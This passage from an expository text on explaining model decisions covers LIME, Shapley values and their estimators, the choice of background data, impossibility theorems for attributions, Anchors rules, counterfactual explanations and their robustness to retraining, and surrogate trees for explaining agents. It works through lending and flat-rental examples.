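while giving a non-zero weight to at most $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long. LIME therefore picks them with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares. These weights are the attributions.

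Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, though explaining one image prediction from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

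The same paper describes two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no particular patch is responsible, so no list of patches will explain the label. And if the model's output is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear surrogate will match it. The paper suggests reporting how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs, and a LIME explanation is hard to judge without that figure. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting also adds uncertainty. The samples are random, so a second run can give somewhat different weights, and the explainer has to choose $\sigma$ without much guidance.

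### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. To explain a prediction, the method treats the inputs as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of reference cases, called the background data.

Suppose someone reveals the inputs of a case one at a time, while hidden inputs take their values from the background data. The output starts at the background average, changes as each input is revealed, and ends at the model's actual output. Each change counts as the contribution of the input just revealed. Its size can depend on which inputs came earlier, so an input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

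As a formula, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in the subset $S$ keep the values of the case and all the others come from the background data. With $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) lists the four requirements that lead to this formula. The attributions must add up to the whole gap. Two inputs that always make the same difference must get the same attribution, and an input that never makes a difference must get zero. When two models are added together, each input's attribution must be the sum of its attributions in the separate models. Shapley proved that only one rule meets all four requirements. These requirements were meant for sharing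 winnings fairly, and it isn't obvious that someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs the same things.

### The cost, and how far estimators reduce it

The formula requires $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ inputs, which is 1,024 subsets for 10 inputs and 1,073,741,824 for 30. At a thousand subsets a second, dividing a single prediction among 30 inputs would take about twelve days. Each subset also requires one model call per row of background data, so with 50 rows the total is about 54 billion calls.

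Programs that use the model's structure can often avoid this. Decision trees, for example, have fast exact algorithms. A model-agnostic explainer has to estimate, and the simplest way is to draw some orders at random and average the contributions. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Running each order backwards as well greatly reduces the error. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse give the exact answer if no interaction in the model involves more than two inputs.

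Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), estimates the same values by regression. It follows LIME's recipe of removing inputs, querying the model and fitting a weighted linear model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accordingly treats it as one setting of a general scheme for approximating a model with a simpler one. The weights differ from LIME's, however. A subset with $k$ of the $n$ inputs gets the weight

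$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

With ten inputs, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. If the fit includes every subset and its coefficients must add up to the gap, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If it uses only a sample of subsets, they are estimates.

Kernel SHAP also improves when the explainer queries each subset $S$ together with its complement $S^c$, the inputs that $S$ leaves out. Researchers had used paired queries for years before *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved in general why they work. Any $v$ is the sum of an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S) - v(S^c)]$, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S) + v(S^c)]$. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and paired queries separate the two, so the even part no longer affects the estimate. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that, with paired queries,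 Kernel SHAP's linear fit gives exactly the same estimates as a fit that also includes all interactions between two inputs.

The best estimators of the last two years fit models more flexible than a linear one. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, train a tree-based surrogate on the sampled subsets, compute the surrogate's Shapley values exactly, and then correct them using the differences between the surrogate and the model. On eight datasets, with 40 subsets per input for every method, this method's average squared error was 11 times lower than that of sampling orders, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's, and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, which has a better way of sampling subsets than Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP does better with far fewer subsets, because there is then too little data to train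 the trees well.

Fumagalli and colleagues use their result about odd parts to build an estimator called OddSHAP, which picks out the interactions that seem to matter and fits only their odd terms. At about 100 subsets per input, it had the best average rank of eleven estimators across eight tasks. One task was a cancer dataset with 30 inputs, where OddSHAP evaluated 2,281 of about a billion possible subsets. Its squared error was about an eighth of Leverage SHAP's and a twenty-sixth of that from sampling orders. Another estimator, which assumes there are no interactions among five or more inputs, did even better on this dataset. But it did badly on a language model and an image model, where such interactions are common, so it is a good choice only for someone who already knows a fair amount about the model.

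All of these methods decide how to sample subsets before seeing any outputs. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses subsets one at a time, always taking the one whose output should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This makes sense when each evaluation is slow, for example because it involves retraining a model. But choosing the subsets was also slow, and a run of 2,048 evaluations could take 23 hours. A successor, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026), removes most of this overhead by modeling only the odd part and updating its calculations less often, which made it 233 to 1,634 times faster at about the same accuracy. It had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 subsets, and sometimes needed only half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. The remaining overhead is worthwhile if evaluating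 a subset takes a tenth of a second or more, but at a hundredth of a second OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner.

For an ordinary table of data with a few dozen inputs, a few thousand subsets are therefore usually enough, and the amount of computation is no longer a good reason to avoid Shapley values. But these studies measure error as distance from the exact Shapley values, so even with a perfect estimator, it would still be an open question what people can learn about the model from those values.

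### The match with additive utility

For an additive model they tell a lot. Suppose the model's output is $\sum_i w_i u_i(x_i)$, a weighted sum of ratings like the score for the flats. Revealing input $i$ replaces its average background rating with its actual rating and leaves the other terms alone. The output therefore moves by the same amount whether input $i$ comes first, last or in between, and averaging over the orders changes nothing:

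$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big(u_i(x_i) - E[u_i]\big),$$

where $E[u_i]$ is the average rating in the background data.

If every rating averages 0.5 in the background data, an average flat scores 0.50. For flat A, revealing the price raises the score from 0.50 to 0.65, revealing the space then lowers it to 0.62, and revealing the location raises it to 0.70.

| | Price | Space | Location | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
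| Flat A | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Flat B | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| A minus B | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |

The bottom row matches the one computed from the formula, because the background averages cancel when one flat's attributions are subtracted from the other's. Someone who can only query the scorer can therefore reconstruct the whole comparison and shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, just as someone with the formula could. A more direct way to get the bottom row is to compute flat A's Shapley values with flat B as the only background case.

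In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove the general result that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, however curved, its Shapley values recover those functions. This holds even for strongly correlated inputs, as long as the hidden inputs take their background values regardless of the revealed ones. They also trained an additive model on a travel dataset and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. For the input they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

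The match has two limits even here. A Shapley value gives the product of weight and rating without separating them. Flat A's 0.15 for price could come from a weight of 0.5 and a rating 0.3 above average, or a weight of 0.3 and a rating 0.5 above average. The model must also be additive on the scale that the explainer analyses, so the probabilities from a logistic scorecard must first be converted back to log-odds.

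The calculation also shows whether a model is additive. If an input's contribution is the same in every order, that input doesn't interact with the others. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that comparing contributions across orders can also identify separate groups of interacting inputs. Agreement across a handful of orders is only evidence, but it requires no extra computation, and software that prints only the averages discards it.

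### Two lenders with the same attributions

When a model isn't additive, the averaging hides information an applicant may badly need. For example, two lenders might check whether an applicant has a steady income and a good credit history. The first gives 0.5 for each. The second gives 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The applicant has both, and the background case has neither.

| Inputs present | First lender | Second lender |
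|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0.5 | 0 |
| History only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of history** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the second lender, whichever input comes first contributes nothing and the other contributes 1. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each input's average contribution is 0.5. An applicant who saw only the attributions would conclude that the lenders work the same way. But if both approve any score of at least 0.4 and the applicant loses the income, the first lender's score falls to 0.5 and it still approves the application, while the second lender's score falls to 0 and it refuses.

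Bordt and von Luxburg show that this happens with every model that has interactions. They split the output into terms $f_i$ for single inputs, $f_{ij}$ for pairs, $f_{ijk}$ for triples and so on, and prove that each Shapley value collects equal shares of all the terms its input belongs to:

$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

The first lender's model has two single terms of 0.5. The second lender's model has one pair term of 1, which the formula divides in half. Both models therefore give each input a share of 0.5, so nobody can work out the terms from the shares. An input can also get a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions, if these have opposite signs and cancel out.

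One remedy is to report the interactions separately, and Bordt and von Luxburg define a family of attributions that does this for groups of inputs up to any chosen size. With pairs included, the second lender's explanation becomes "income 0, history 0, both together 1", which is exactly right. But ten inputs form 45 pairs, and thirty form 435. Larger groups are also hard to measure. In a test on an artificial checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate an interaction among three inputs precisely. They could detect one among seven, but measuring its size precisely would have taken far too many samples.

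Whether LIME distinguishes the two lenders depends on its width. If all four combinations of inputs get equal weight, the linear surrogate for the second lender has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for the first. The only sign of a difference is that the surrogate is off by 0.25 on all four outputs. As the width shrinks, the combinations with one input missing get much more weight than the one with both missing, and the coefficients approach 1 and 1. These coefficients correctly show that losing either input would reduce the applicant's score to 0. For this applicant's question, LIME with a narrow width is more informative than the Shapley values, although its coefficients add up to 2 for a score of 1.

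### Choosing the background data

Every Shapley value is measured relative to background data, so changing the background can reverse its sign. In the same model, Flat A's price rating of 0.8 contributes +0.15 when the background flats have an average rating of 0.5, but −0.05 when they come from a cheap town where the average is 0.9. Both values are correct for their respective backgrounds.

With an additive model, the choice of background does limited damage because the background cancels out of any comparison between two options. This no longer holds when inputs interact. Suppose the second lender's background case has a good history but no income. Revealing the history then changes nothing, while revealing the income raises the score from 0 to 1, whichever is revealed first. Income gets the full 1 and history gets 0, whereas the earlier background gave them half each.

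The background should therefore depend on what the person wants to know. If they ask why the bank refused them when it accepted others, the accepted applicants are a sensible reference group. If they are choosing between two flats, the reference is the other flat. Software often defaults to a sample of the training data, so the explanation shows why this case differs from a typical one. That may be what the person wants to know, but an explanation such as "your income lowered your score" is incomplete unless it also says whose income theirs was compared with.

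LIME makes a similar but less formal choice when it deletes a word or turns a patch of an image grey. The grey patch is still part of the input, and the model may respond to its colour.

### Inputs that go together

The interventional method fills in the hidden inputs by drawing them from the background data without regard to the revealed inputs. The observational method draws them only from cases that match the revealed inputs. The two methods give the same result when the inputs are independent, but can differ sharply when they aren't.

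Suppose a lender's model uses only income, scoring 1 for high and 0 for low. Half the population has a high income and lives in the north of the city, and the other half has a low income and lives in the south. A northern applicant with a high income scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The interventional method attributes all of that difference to income and none to the postcode. Under the observational method, the postcode reveals the income, so whichever input is considered first accounts for the full 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25. The applicant would read that the postcode helped, although the model never used it.

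The interventional version seems clearly preferable for a rationale, which should show what drove the output. Witter and colleagues also chose it for their experiments, because it takes less computation and is easier to interpret. When inputs are dependent, it is also the only version that preserves the separate parts of an additive model. However, it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high income in the south of this city. The training data contained nothing like them, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still enter the average. Treating inputs that always move together as a single input can reduce the problem, though it makes the explanation less detailed.

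A reader can't tell from the software's label which version it computes. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* starts from the observational version but estimates it by assuming independent inputs, which in practice gives the interventional version. Mayer and Wüthrich note that TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for decision trees, usually gives different results from the sampling methods because it follows the observational version.

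### What attributions can't reveal about changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, attributions are not safe to use as forecasts, though people often read them that way. A positive number for income doesn't necessarily mean that earning more would help, and a number near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the input doesn't matter. The paper gives the example of a cancer research team that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the survival result.

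The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the background average. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a reference case to the case being explained. The theorems don't cover LIME or the plain slope at the case.

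A model with one input is enough to show why the inference fails. Suppose an applicant earns €40,000, while half of the background cases have incomes of €20,000 and the other half have incomes of €60,000.

| Income | €20,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Second model's score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both models average 0.5 on the background cases and give the applicant 0.6, so completeness requires an attribution of +0.1 in both. If each model's score follows a straight line between these points, a raise helps the applicant under the first model and hurts them under the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, since each function in a sum then behaves like a model with one input. In general, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both, because its output far from the case can be adjusted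 to produce the required average.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the consequence for a user who relies on attributions to decide which of two behaviours a model has, for instance whether its prediction rises or falls with income. If the user's rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model whose prediction rises, then for some models whose prediction falls it is right at most 10% of the time, or arbitrarily close to 10%. The user would do as well by ignoring the attributions and answering "rising" at random 90% of the time.

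The theorem requires background data that include points far from the case being explained, and a class of models flexible enough to vary freely at those points. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, so the inference can still be made for them with some extra information. For example, Flat A's attribution for space is −0.03 even though more space would raise its score. A reader who knows that the score is linear and that the flat's space rating is 0.1 below average can divide −0.03 by −0.1 to recover the weight of 0.3.

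Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case, with an average-case calculation and an experiment on trained models. For a simple family of one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. For the experiment, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and slope-based methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The tests concerned changes of up to a tenth of an input's range, which favours local methods. They show that Shapley values are a poor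 guide to small changes, but not that they misstate how the gap from the average divides among the inputs.

The paper's constructive advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model about that. To find out whether a model responds to an input, for example, the explainer can try random values of the input near the case and see whether the output moves. If the model ignores the input, this never raises a false alarm. If the output does change by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, and its slope never exceeds $L$, then $m$ queries detect this with probability at least

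$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^m.$$

With a change of 0.01 in the output, a range of 0.05 and a maximum slope of 1, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries have a 92% chance of at least one success. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

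Many questions are much narrower than that. To find out what would happen without the income, the applicant needs only one query to each lender. The answers, 0.5 and 0, distinguish the two models, which the Shapley values could not do.

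## Giving rules and smallest changes as reasons

Rules and counterfactual explanations systematically use queries like the one that distinguished the two lenders. A rule is a list of conditions under which the decision holds, whatever the other inputs are. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Neither requires a score, so both work on a model that returns only "approved" or "refused".

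### Precision and coverage

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a way to find rules for any classifier. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case, that is enough to produce the model's output with high probability. In one example, a neural network rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor is the words "not" and "bad", because the network rates nearly all similar sentences that contain both as positive.

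Two numbers describe a rule $A$ for a case $x$. Both are probabilities over altered versions $z$ of the case:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(z \text{ satisfies } A\big).$$

A rule's precision is how often the model makes the same decision when the rule applies, and its coverage is how often the rule applies. For a table of data, the explainer makes an altered case by keeping the inputs that the rule mentions and copying the rest from a randomly chosen real row. For text, it keeps the words that the rule mentions and replaces the others with similar words of the same part of speech.

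Suppose an applicant to the same two lenders has both a steady income and a good credit history. Both lenders approve applicants who score at least 0.4. Half of the altered cases have a steady income and, independently, half have a good history.

| Rule for "approved" | Coverage | Precision, first lender | Precision, second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Steady income | 50% | 100% | 50% |
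| Good history | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 100% | 100% |

If the explainer requires a precision of 95%, either a steady income or a good history alone is a sufficient reason at the first lender, but only the two together are sufficient at the second. If the cut-off were 0.6, the rules would correctly be the same for both lenders, because the lenders would make the same decision about every applicant and differ only in their scores.

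A rule's precision depends on the altered cases used to measure it, much as a Shapley value depends on its background data. If 96% of the altered cases had a good history, "steady income" alone would have a precision of 96% at the second lender and would pass the test. The applicant would then read that a steady income was enough, although this lender refuses everyone without a good history.

### The Anchors search

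Twelve possible conditions can form 4,095 different rules, and each precision is an average that the explainer can only estimate by querying the model. The search therefore builds rules one condition at a time and saves its queries for the rules that are hardest to tell apart:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that is true of the case. Drop any extended rule whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, since further conditions can only lower it.
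3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates, with an upper and a lower bound for each. Keep sampling the candidate that looks best and the rival with the highest upper bound, until the rival can't be better by more than a small tolerance. (With several rules to keep, apply the same idea to the boundary between those kept and those dropped.)
4. Keep the ten best candidates. If the lower bound of one is above the required precision, record it as an anchor, provided that it has more coverage than the previous best.
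5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left, then return the recorded anchor.

Ribeiro and colleagues required anchors to have a precision of 95%. On a model that predicts whether loans will go bad, one anchor was a FICO credit score of at most 649, with no condition on the loan amount. For a loan that the model expected to be repaid, the anchor was a credit score between 649 and 699 together with an amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

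The sampling takes a long time when the model is slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, compared with under 10 seconds for three models of tabular data. Their version stores the short, general rules from the early rounds of each search. For a new input, it takes the rule of a similar earlier input, swaps in the closest matching words, and resumes the search from there. This cut the average for Llama 3 to 59 seconds, but the rules were slightly longer (5.4 conditions instead of 4.3). According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the most coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation. Short rules tend to have high coverage, but the shortest anchor may not have the most.

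### How well people apply rules

A reader can see where a rule stops applying, but not where a list of weights does. To test whether this helps, Ribeiro and colleagues showed one or two explanations to 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students then predicted the model's output for new cases, answering "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, students who had seen one anchor got 100% of their predictions right, compared with 68% for students who had seen one LIME explanation. The anchor group also took less time, 13 seconds per prediction instead of 29, but made predictions for only 43% of the cases, while the LIME group did so for 89%. That works out to correct predictions for about 43% of all cases with anchors and 61% with LIME. Across all the tasks, students got 87% to 100%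 of their predictions right with anchors and 58% to 98% with LIME. Anchors therefore seem better when a wrong generalisation would be harmful, and LIME may be better when a rough guess about every case is more useful than a reliable answer about some.

Anchors become unwieldy near the boundary between two decisions. The income model put one man's probability of earning more than $50,000 at only 0.57, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of his twelve recorded attributes, including his country, race and occupation. A reader learns little from such a long rule except that the decision was close.

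Two anchors can also contradict each other if both apply to a new case but predict different outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely because each rule has high precision. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such conflicts with a logic solver and found that Anchors doesn't prevent them. A precision of 95% allows a rule to be wrong for one altered case in twenty, so a rationale shouldn't present an anchor as a policy the model always follows.

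### The smallest change that reverses a decision

The man near the income boundary would learn more from hearing which small change would have moved him across it. In its simplest form, a counterfactual explanation is the solution $x'$ of

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the model's decision on } x' \text{ differs from its decision on } x,$$

where $d$ is a distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who made the method popular, turned the condition into a penalty, so that a computer can search by following the model's slope:

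$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - t\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $t$ is the desired output, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on reaching it than on staying close to the original case. If the explainer can't compute slopes, it can sample points at increasing distances from that case until one of them gets the other decision.

Whether a change is "small" depends on the explainer's choice of $d$. A common choice divides the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, then averages over the inputs. If the typical spread is €12,000 for income and €4,000 for debt, an extra €3,000 of income counts as 0.25 and paying off €2,000 of debt counts as 0.5. The explanation would then present the higher income as the smaller change, although many people would find it easier to pay off the debt.

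Researchers therefore add further requirements:

- **Plausibility.** The changed case should resemble cases that occur. In this literature the word describes the changed input, not how convincing a rationale sounds. An explainer can require $x'$ to lie near real data, or rule out impossible combinations, such as an unemployed person with a high salary.
- **Actionability.** The person must be able to make the change. The search holds fixed anything like a date of birth, and lets other inputs move only in possible directions, since nobody can have fewer years of work experience next year.
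- **Diversity.** Several different counterfactuals are more useful than one, because the explainer rarely knows what is easy for the person. The search can reward a set of answers for being far from one another as well as close to the case.

These requirements tend to make the change larger, and none of them ensures that it will have the same effect in the real world as in the model. For example, taking a second job may raise an applicant's income but also change the employment record that the lender considers.

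The two lenders again differ in what would have to change to reverse a decision. The first lender would refuse the approved applicant only if the applicant lost both the income and the good history, while the second would refuse if either were lost. An applicant who has neither would need to gain only one of them to be approved by the first lender, but both to be approved by the second.

If the utility function is known, finding the counterfactual takes only arithmetic. Flat B lost to flat A by 0.09. Price has a weight of 0.5, so flat B would have won if its price rating had been more than 0.18 higher. Improving space or location alone would not have been enough, because a perfect rating would have added only 0.06 for space or 0.08 for location. The landlord can see from this what to change, but not that flat B was ahead on space, which the decomposition shows. The inputs a counterfactual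 changes to get a different decision are not necessarily the ones that counted most in the original decision.

### How much one counterfactual reveals

To verify a counterfactual, whether it came from a search program or a language model, the explainer only has to enter the changed case and see whether the decision changes. It is harder to show that no smaller change would have worked. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call a counterfactual strong if it is the closest possible one. A strong counterfactual at distance 3 guarantees that every case less than 3 away gets the original decision. Practical programs search locally and return a weak counterfactual, which is any case with the other decision. A weak counterfactual justifies telling an applicant that "an income of €43,000 would have been enough", but not that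 "you needed €43,000".

Günther and colleagues also ask what an explanation reveals about the rest of the model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could have made the same prediction to a less complex set, where complexity means how well the set can fit random labels. They prove that counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. For example, a lender's model could approve an income of €43,000 but refuse €43,100.

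Counterfactuals become informative if we know a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 0.5, the score at €43,000 is 0.55, and the score never changes by more than 0.02 per €1,000. Then the model must approve every income between €40,500 and €45,500, other things being equal. Similarly, anchors are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single cases are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar cases. That is fair for an auditor who wants to understand the whole model, but it seems too strong for an applicant who wants one way to get approved, because a verified counterfactual provides one however complex the model is.

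### After the model is retrained

A verified counterfactual can still fail if the lender retrains its model while the applicant is working towards the change. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for up to 250 unfavourable predictions per network. They then checked the same counterfactuals on 200 altered versions of each network. Each version had a new random seed, altered training data (resampled, added, deleted or mislabelled), different training settings, a different size, or only small random changes to its weights.

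| Method | Still valid after the change (range over datasets) | Average distance, home-loan data |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52–68% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training case with the other decision | 82–95% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97–99% | 0.92 |
| RobX, ordinary threshold | 99.9–100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100% | 1.37 |

The plain method often fails because it stops just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift can undo the result. On a breast-cancer dataset, retraining with only a new random seed invalidated half of its counterfactuals, although a new seed changed fewer than 5% of ordinary predictions on average across the datasets. RobX avoids this by adding small random changes to a candidate and checking that the model's output stays favourable and steady. If it doesn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a stable training case. BetaRCE instead tests candidates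 on a collection of retrained models. The added safety requires a larger change from the applicant. On the home-loan data, the change required by the ordinary version of RobX was more than twice as large as the plain method's.

Other methods use the same idea. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes Forel and colleagues' method for random forests, which treats validity as a probability over random retrainings. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the user sets the minimum average probability of the desired outcome across a group of models.

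Formal guarantees for counterfactuals cover only certain model changes. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a bound that guarantees a counterfactual stays valid under a model change of a given size, but an applicant can't know how large the lender's next change will be. On the breast-cancer data, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested one method with a guarantee for small changes to the weights. They found that 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under such changes, but only 11% did after ordinary retraining with a new seed, which the guarantee didn't cover.

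The benchmark used only tables of numbers and didn't check whether people could carry out the changes, but its results are still a good reason to put a date on every counterfactual. A lender could go further and promise to approve applicants who make the stated change within a fixed period, a guarantee that no choice of algorithm can provide.

### Trees that imitate the whole model

Someone who needs to understand many decisions would have to collect many anchors or counterfactuals. They could instead use a surrogate tree, a single decision tree that imitates the model across all inputs. The explainer runs the model on a large set of inputs and trains the tree to predict the model's outputs instead of the true answers. Each path from the top of the tree to a decision is then a rule.

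The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of $m$ fresh inputs on which the tree $g$ agrees with the model $f$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big].$$

Unlike accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth, fidelity compares a surrogate's predictions with the model's, so a good surrogate should reproduce the model's mistakes. Fidelity also needs a baseline. If a lender's model refuses 90% of applicants, a decision tree that refuses everybody has 90% fidelity but explains nothing. The explainer should therefore report agreement separately for approvals and refusals.

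High fidelity doesn't show that the tree is faithful to the model's reasons. In the earlier example of a city where everyone in the north has a high income and everyone in the south a low one, a tree that looks only at the postcode has 100% fidelity to a model that uses only income, but every reason it gives is wrong. The explainer can expose the error by querying the model on a southern applicant with a high income, but a test set of real residents contains no such applicant. It therefore helps to test some combinations that break the usual correlations.

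A tree's routes can mislead even when the tree copies the model perfectly. A tree for the first lender might ask about income first, approve anyone who has one, and ask the others about their credit history. An applicant with a good history and no income then gets the rule "if no steady income and good history, then approved", as if lacking an income had helped. The income condition is redundant, since this lender approves anyone with a good history. Siala and colleagues looked for redundant conditions in trees trained with the popular library scikit-learn and found some in all 175 classification trees for which the analysis finished in time. On average, a third of the conditions could be removed, one at a time, without changing any prediction, because other routes led to the same decision for the cases affected. Among trees with redundant conditions from a program that searches for the optimal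 tree, the average was 10%. Before giving a route as a reason, the explainer should therefore try removing each condition and keep only those that affect the decision.

Ribeiro and colleagues object more generally that a simple tree can't reproduce everything a complex model does, and that readers can't tell where the two differ. A partial remedy is to use the tree only for cases where it agrees with the model.

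### Agents known only by their states and actions

This remedy is part of a method for explaining agents, such as robots and game players. Reward decomposition needs the agent's separate rewards, but *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses only the states an agent encounters and the actions it takes.

The main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The agents follow one of three strategies: explore every room first ("search"), deal with rubble and victims as they find them ("rescue"), or walk a fixed pattern and ignore both.

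First, a decision tree learns to imitate the agent. If the tree trained only on states that the agent visits, one wrong move could take it to a state missing from its training data, where it would make further mistakes. The DAgger algorithm avoids this by repeatedly letting the tree act, recording what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, and retraining the tree on the enlarged dataset. The method therefore needs an agent that someone can still run, since a log of past behaviour wouldn't show what the agent would do in new states.

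Next, the explainer follows the tree from top to bottom for the state in question and lists the conditions along the way, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The conditions on a searching agent's path mostly concern whether rooms have been explored, while those on a rescuing agent's path concern rubble. Finally, a language model writes the explanation from a description of the environment, an account of what the path means, three worked examples, and the path with the action.

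The system explains an action only if the tree chooses the same action as the agent. In the search-and-rescue task, the trees matched 83% to 100% of the agents' actions, depending on the role and strategy. They matched 78% in the video game Pacman and 75% in a simple navigation task, so roughly a quarter of the actions in those two tasks would get no explanation.

One test used ambiguous states, in which the agent's move fits both searching and rescuing. An expert judged explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4 for 20 such states per strategy. When the agent was searching, the explanations named its strategy correctly in 90% of the states if GPT-4 received the path. They were correct in 0% if it instead received samples of the agent's states and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour. In these two cases, GPT-4 defaulted to describing an agent on a rescue mission as rescuing, which also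 explains why its explanations were correct in 60% and 70% of the states when the agent really was rescuing.

Twenty states is a small sample, and a current model might learn more from the raw samples than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. But no model could infer the strategy from one ambiguous move alone. The path also revealed the strategy better than it revealed the destination. In ambiguous states, only 35% of the explanations for the searching agent named the right room.

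### Whether the explanations help people

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people, mostly university students, to predict an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The explanations came from the path, samples of states and actions, a plain listing of the path's conditions, or a human expert.

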